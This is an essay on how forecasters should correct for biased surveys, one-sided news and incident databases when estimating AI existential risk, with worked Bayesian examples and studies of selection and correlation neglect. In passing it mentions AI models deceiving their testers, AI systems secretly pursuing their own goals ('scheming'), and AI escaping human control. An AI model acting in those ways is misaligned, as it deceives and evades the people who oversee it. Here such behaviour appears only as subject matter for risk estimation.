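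Some people enter the field because they are uncertain. Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute although he was less worried than Tsimerman. He had always been more anxious about climate change than about AI, and he wanted to find out whether he was wrong.

The effect of selection is clearest in two groups with extreme estimates, neither of which is a fair sample of experts. The audience that Kestin and Soares polled at the Harvard event gave a median of 40% to 60% before hearing the talk, roughly ten times the median of the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause.

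Selection can also lower estimates. Researchers who think AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build it or, like Coxon, may quit. Those who remain in AI companies are then less worried on average than those who have left. Surveys of AI researchers may therefore miss some of the most worried people. Many of the least worried don't work on AI safety, so surveys of safety researchers miss them.

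The 2023 AI Impacts survey tried to reach the whole field by contacting researchers who had published at leading conferences, but only about 15% of them responded. Christiano estimated how much this could matter in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Suppose researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to answer as the others. If f is their true share of the field, their share of the answers would be:

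$$\frac{3f}{3f + (1-f)}$$

f would have to be about 18% to produce the roughly 40% that the survey found. Even after correcting for a bias this strong, nearly one in five researchers would see a risk of at least 10%, about half the share in the survey. The bias was probably smaller, because AI Impacts paid participants and gave people few hints about the subject before they decided whether to take part.

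*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) seems to contradict the AI Impacts results. Karanam's team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found little concern about extinction. But one of the survey's main questions asked what worried people most. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily name misinformation instead, because it is already happening. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but this also doesn't tell us what probability they give to extinction.

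Journalists then choose which estimates the public sees. In September, Axios listed individual estimates ranging from Hinton's 10–20% to 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. The list's most prominent skeptic, Yann LeCun, gave no percentage and said only that doom was "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Every individual's number was at least 10%, although the median AI researcher had said 5% and the median superforecaster less than 1%. People who think the risk is negligible often refuse to put a number on it, so even a fair-minded journalist would find it hard to compile a balanced list.

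AI systems may learn from the same lopsided record. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their figure of 10% is twice the median among the researchers surveyed. The models all learned from much of the same human writing, so they should not be counted as 241 new experts.

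### Discussion without agreement

Concerned and skeptical forecasters still disagreed widely about AI risk after eight weeks of discussion, which suggests that different evidence wasn't the only reason for their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports the experiment, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2023 with 11 concerned and 11 skeptical forecasters. The participants read each other's arguments, questioned experts and looked for events that would change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

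The two groups agreed about more than these numbers suggest. Both thought that AI would very probably surpass human abilities by 2100, so expectations of slow progress don't explain why the skeptics were less worried. Because the groups also had similar expectations for the next few years, events before 2030 are unlikely to settle much of their disagreement.

They differed more about where the burden of proof lies. The skeptics started from the fact that humanity has survived every earlier technology, and they wanted strong evidence before giving much weight to a new way for everyone to die. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than humans was dangerous by default, so they wanted strong evidence that people could control it. Neither starting point comes from news coverage, so correcting for lopsided coverage would leave most of the gap.

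After eight weeks, the groups' estimates still differed by a factor of about 170, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. But much of the gap depended on the deadline. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including some short of extinction, the skeptics' median was about 30% and the concerned group's about 40%.

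## How should a forecaster correct for one-sided attention?

A forecaster who suspects that news about AI is lopsided should try to estimate what it leaves out, not just trust bad news less. The missing evidence may be reassuring or alarming, so a good correction can lower or raise the risk estimate.

### What one-sided reporting does to a belief

Suppose the world is either dangerous or safe, and AI companies keep doing things that can turn out well or badly, such as releasing new models. These events turn out badly 60% of the time in the dangerous world and 30% of the time in the safe one. The press reports 90% of the bad events but only 20% of the good ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

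A bad event is twice as likely in the dangerous world, so its likelihood ratio is 2. The ratio for a good event is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. In the safe world, ten typical events include three bad ones and seven good ones, and on average the press reports 2.7 of the bad and 1.4 of the good. A reader who takes these reports at face value multiplies the odds of danger by:

$$2^{2.7} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right)^{1.4} \approx 2.97$$

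If the reader started at 5%, they end at 13.5%, although these are exactly the events that a safe world should produce.

The press did not report the other 5.9 events. Good events are more likely to go unreported, and the safe world has more of them, so silence is evidence of safety:

$$\frac{P(\text{silence if dangerous})}{P(\text{silence if safe})} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.38}{0.59} \approx 0.64$$

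A reader who knows there were ten events can apply this ratio to each of the 5.9 they heard nothing about. This lowers the multiplier from 2.97 to 0.22 and the estimate from 5% to about 1.2%.

A reader who knows how selective the press is, but not how many events there were, can still work out that 87% of reports would be bad in the dangerous world and 66% in the safe one. For this reader, the likelihood ratio is only 1.32 for a bad report and 0.38 for a good one. The table shows how each kind of reader would change the odds of danger after ten typical events in each world.

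| Reader | Safe world | Dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the reports at face value | ×2.97 | ×27 |
| Knows the reporting rates but not the number of events | ×0.54 | ×2.1 |
| Knows both and counts silence | ×0.22 | ×5.1 |
| Sees every event | ×0.16 | ×6.8 |

If forecasters know how many events there were, it is a mistake to correct for negative news by trusting each bad report less, as people often do. The press reports 90% of bad events in either world, so the reporting rate cancels out and a reported bad event keeps its full likelihood ratio of 2. The face-value reader's mistake is to ignore the events that went unreported.

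### Why people overlook missing evidence

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people notice what they haven't been shown. Participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each person saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to reach three. Participants knew this rule and earned more money for accurate answers.

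In one round, people first saw 150 and then 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But anyone who guessed "above" could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100, and so about 70 each on average. That makes the best estimate 110. The 74 people in this group gave a median answer of 120. The median was 110 in a control group of 38 people who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

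The average combines two different kinds of response. Across three versions of the experiment, about 60% of participants mostly either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Among those who used a consistent method, 87% did one or the other. If newspaper readers are similar, a general warning to discount bad news about AI would be too weak for some and unnecessary for others.

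Almost 80% of participants knew what numbers above 100 would average when Enke asked them, but the hidden numbers apparently didn't occur to them during the task. Feedback on earlier rounds made no difference, while a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the neglect roughly in half. When Lichtenstein and colleagues warned people about publicity, their estimates of causes of death didn't improve, perhaps because they were told that their memories were biased but not what specifically was missing.

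Participants in the experiment also had a much easier task than news readers do, because they knew how many numbers the computer had hidden and why. Nobody knows how many uneventful safety tests AI companies ran last month.

Selection neglect can make people too optimistic as well. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found this in an investment game in which people learned from others' results. A reader who hears mostly from successful AI companies could likewise overestimate the industry's prospects.

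### Counting one source many times

Readers also make mistakes when the evidence is visible but repetitive. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers made independent estimates of equal quality. In one round these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. A control group saw all four. The other group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. People in this group could work out the original estimates, but anyone who averaged the four figures they saw would answer 9.88, because every figure included the 12.

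Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant on a scale from 0, for a correct answer, to 1, for treating the overlapping reports as independent. The median was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the control group, with 47 people in each. A statistical model that sorted participants into two types classified 83% of those with overlapping reports as strongly neglecting the overlap and 17% as nearly rational. Larger rewards did not reduce the neglect, but it disappeared in a simpler version of the task.

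In a 2013 working paper, Enke and Zimmermann also tested people with real newspaper articles. One article reported a joint forecast by several German research institutes that the country's economy would grow by 0.9% in 2012. Another reported that one of these institutes had predicted 1.3%. The joint forecast already included that institute's view, and the article about it named the institutes, but readers still gave the 1.3% extra weight. In an experimental market, the same double-counting pushed prices too high in some rounds and too low in others.

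Correlation neglect exaggerates the effect of a shared source, whether its claims are alarming or reassuring. If twenty newspapers repeat a reassuring statement from an AI company, readers who treat the reports as independent evidence will become too calm. Repetition raises estimates of AI risk only if people repeat alarming claims more than reassuring ones.

A standard formula from statistics gives a rough correction. If n reports are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they contain as much information as this many independent reports:

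$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Twenty articles with a correlation (ρ) of 0.8 count as 20/16.2, or about 1.2, independent articles. Even a million would count as only about 1.25, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% and reads twenty articles about Jacob Coxon's resignation, each of which would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 on its own. Treating the articles as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300, and raise the estimate above 99%. Treating them as equivalent to 1.2 independent articles would raise it to about 8%.

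Tracing news articles to their sources and counting those is usually easier than estimating the correlation between the articles, which nobody can measure precisely and which varies widely between pairs. Twenty articles that all quote Coxon's message count as one source, and a leaked test result reported in one of them counts as a second.

### A procedure

A forecaster can turn these lessons into six steps:

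1. Find the denominator, meaning the number of releases, tests or conversations that could have gone wrong.
2. Trace each report to its source, and count sources instead of articles.
3. Ask what anyone would have published if things had gone well.
4. Estimate how much bad news companies are withholding.
5. Make predictions that will come due soon, and score them.
6. Combine the result with other people's forecasts.

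The number of AI failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support on the subject. The failure rate fell from about 60% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, but the number of failures rose from about 2.4 million conversations to 4 million because the total number of such conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million.

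These numbers are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. OpenAI had also measured bad responses in conversations it considered challenging, so the true failure rates were probably lower. When Mengesha's team allowed for uncertainty, they put a weight of 59% on their conclusion that use had grown while each conversation became safer, 10% on both getting worse, and 32% on the data being inconclusive.

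The right denominator also depends on the question. A parent deciding whether a child should use a chatbot needs the failure rate per conversation, while someone forecasting a catastrophe needs the total risk, because a single failure could be enough to cause one. If AI systems became half as likely to escape human control each time they ran, but ran three times as often, the overall risk would rise by about half.

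Better data would help. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests recording near misses, which are failures caught before they do harm, as aviation does through confidential reports. It also suggests getting audit data directly from the organizations that use AI.

### What incident databases miss

Databases of AI incidents get most of their material from the news, so they probably share its biases. The two best-known are the AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which had 9,218. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, and 123 named people had made 84% of the submissions. The OECD's monitor uses language models to find incidents in news articles.

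An incident has to pass six filters to get into a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record, and tell someone who reports it. The database's editors must then find the report and decide that the incident fits their definition. If 70% of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only about 12% would pass all six.

The filters favor some kinds of harm over others. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in another database, AIAAIC, came from the United States. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that people may also hide their use of AI at work or in their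 studies.

For someone worried about loss of control, the most important gap is in technical incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looked for cases of AI systems secretly pursuing goals of their own, and argues that the press is unlikely to cover such cases if nobody dies. Incidents can also take months to reach a database.

Companies that attract more attention can also look more dangerous than they are. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports that OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with American securities regulators except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products may cause more harm, but they also have an enormous number of users and many journalists watching them. Companies' own reports have a similar problem, because a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it.

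Databases can also overcount incidents. The OECD's monitor groups articles over a four-day window, so it may count a story that returns to the news a month later as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

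The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't reliably measure press attention. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that one prolific volunteer often submits many of the articles about an incident. One such volunteer said they stopped when new articles added nothing or they ran out of time.

Comparing one year with the next removes some of these biases, but only if they stay the same. Suppose a database caught 5% of incidents before the warnings of September 2026 and 10% afterward, because journalists had become more interested. The count would double even if AI had become no more dangerous. Over a longer period, the press may report fewer incidents as they become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an index for insurers, predicts both effects in the AI Incident Database and suggests that underreporting is probably much the larger one.

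That is a reasonable guess, so a database is more useful as a minimum than as an estimate. A forecaster can be fairly confident that at least the verified incidents happened, but shouldn't treat a flat count as evidence that the danger has stopped growing.

### What would silence look like?

Enke notes that newspapers rarely run headlines about the absence of a terrorist attack. News about AI is similar. If a company announces that its new model tried to deceive its testers, a forecaster should ask whether the company would have published a clean result too. The forecaster can count the clean results if the company publishes every test, but has to estimate how many tests there were if it publishes only surprises.

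Silence is reassuring only if someone would have reported bad news. If companies in the invented example conceal half the bad events that the press would otherwise have reported, the public hears about 45% of them instead of 90%. The likelihood ratio of silence then rises from 0.64 to about 0.90, so silence is very weak evidence of safety. After ten typical events in the safe world, a reader who knows about the concealment should multiply the odds of danger by 0.53 instead of 0.22.

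If bad events were less likely than good ones to reach the public, silence would be evidence of danger. This could be true of events inside AI companies, which have good reason to announce a successful product and may be able to keep a failed safety test private. But a customer insulted by a chatbot can post a screenshot. A forecaster should therefore use different reporting rates for public and internal events. Late disclosure, as in the Medicare case, also makes recent silence less reassuring.

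Nobody outside the companies knows the true rates, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several plausible rates. If the estimate barely changes, the uncertainty about secrecy doesn't matter much. If it ranges from 1% to 20%, the forecaster should report that range. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an answer when the plausible values of a quantity differ by more than a factor of 100.

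### Scoring predictions

Short-term predictions can show whether a forecaster is too alarmed. Suppose someone makes 40 predictions of bad AI news, such as major security breaches and sudden layoffs, with an average probability of 30%. About 12 should come true. If only four do, the forecaster has probably been overestimating this kind of event. They should also predict good news, to see whether they overestimate all dramatic events or only harmful ones. Checking whether their estimates drift in a predictable direction would help too.

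Forecasters should write down in advance what will count as a hit. If they instead rely on the news to decide which predictions came true, they will remember the disasters that made headlines and overlook the predicted disasters that never happened.

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress, so their past scores give no general reason to assume exaggeration. In contests described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated progress even more than superforecasters did, the reverse of the result of the 2022 tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveying the same experts repeatedly could identify those who respond best to new evidence, which would be more useful than knowing who was most worried.

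### Combining forecasts

A forecaster can use other people's forecasts to correct for their own reading habits, but the result depends on how they combine those forecasts. The simplest methods are to take the median or the average probability. Another common method is to average the log odds, by converting each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), taking the average and converting it back to a probability. The table compares the three methods for five invented forecasts.

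| Forecasts | Median | Average probability | Averaged log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Same, but the lowest is one in a million | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Same, but the highest is 99.99% | 5% | 23.2% | 18.4% |

The median doesn't change when the most extreme answers become more extreme. That makes it the safest choice for a large survey, especially on extinction, where the format of the question can push answers down to one in many millions. But it also discards information that averaged log odds would keep, such as the confidence of someone who says one in a million after studying the question carefully.

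The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to the log-odds method with the example of two experts who give probabilities of 1% and 10%. Averaging their log odds gives 3.2%, and averaging their probabilities gives 5.5%. If one of the experts is right and you have no idea which, 5.5% is correct. If each has part of the relevant evidence, averaging log odds makes more sense.

The method of combining forecasts can change an estimate of AI risk as much as any plausible correction for negative news. In the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group ended with a median of 20% and the skeptics with 0.12%. Averaging these probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging their log odds gives 1.7%. The two groups disagreed mainly about where the burden of proof lies, so it seems more likely that one side is right than that each has half the evidence. That favors an estimate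 closer to 10%, unless the forecaster has a reason to trust one group more.

Overlapping evidence complicates this correction too. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes two experts who each raise their probability that a coin will land heads from one-half to two-thirds. If both saw the same flip land heads, two-thirds is still correct. If they saw different flips land heads, the probability rises to three-quarters, provided that every possible bias of the coin was equally likely at the start.

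Forecasters often "extremize" an average of several forecasts by moving it further from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that a small adjustment is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it when forecasters have different amounts of information. But extremizing can cause large errors for rare events. For example, multiplying the log odds by 1.5 would lower a combined estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1.2%.

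Suppose instead that two forecasters both started at 1% and moved up to 5% because of separate, independent evidence. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio of about 5.2, and together they raise the probability from 1% to about 22%. Extremizing should move the combined forecast away from the forecasters' shared starting point, which may be far below 50%. But most people who forecast AI risk have read many of the same arguments, so it is safer not to extremize at all.

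### How corrections go wrong

Correcting for the same bias twice can be worse than not correcting for it. In the dangerous world of the invented example, a reader who knows the number of events and counts silence should multiply the odds of danger by 5.1. Suppose this reader still thinks the press is too negative, and also lowers the ratio for a bad report from 2 to 1.32 and the ratio for a good report from 0.57 to 0.38. Those lower ratios are right for someone who doesn't know how many events there were. Combined with the silence, they multiply the odds by 0.39, so the reader becomes less worried in a world that is dangerous.

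The same thing can happen less visibly when a forecaster takes an estimate from experts and lowers it to correct for media hype. If the experts have already accounted for the hype, or never relied on the news, the estimate doesn't need that correction. Before adjusting someone else's number, a forecaster should find out what went into it.

Correcting in only one direction is just as risky, and can make a reader much less accurate than not correcting at all. Suppose, as before, that the world is dangerous and companies conceal half the bad events, but a reader corrects only for the press's preference for bad news and assumes that the press reports 90% of bad events. After ten typical events, this reader multiplies the odds of danger by 0.24, whereas a reader who knew the true reporting rate would multiply them by 2.0. A naive reader who didn't treat missing reports as evidence would multiply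 them by 4.2, which is closer to the 6.8 that complete information would justify.

People are especially likely to make this mistake when they already know which answer they want. Someone who thinks the fear of AI is silly can easily list ways the press exaggerates, while someone who is terrified of AI will readily think of things companies might be hiding. A useful check is to write down the strongest reason to raise the estimate and the strongest reason to lower it before calculating either adjustment.

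Finally, a bias in attention is not evidence against the risk itself. If newspapers would print frightening stories whether or not AI was dangerous, those stories should not change a reader's estimate. Lowering the estimate below where it started requires other evidence, such as a long series of safety tests that went well and that someone would have reported if they had gone badly.
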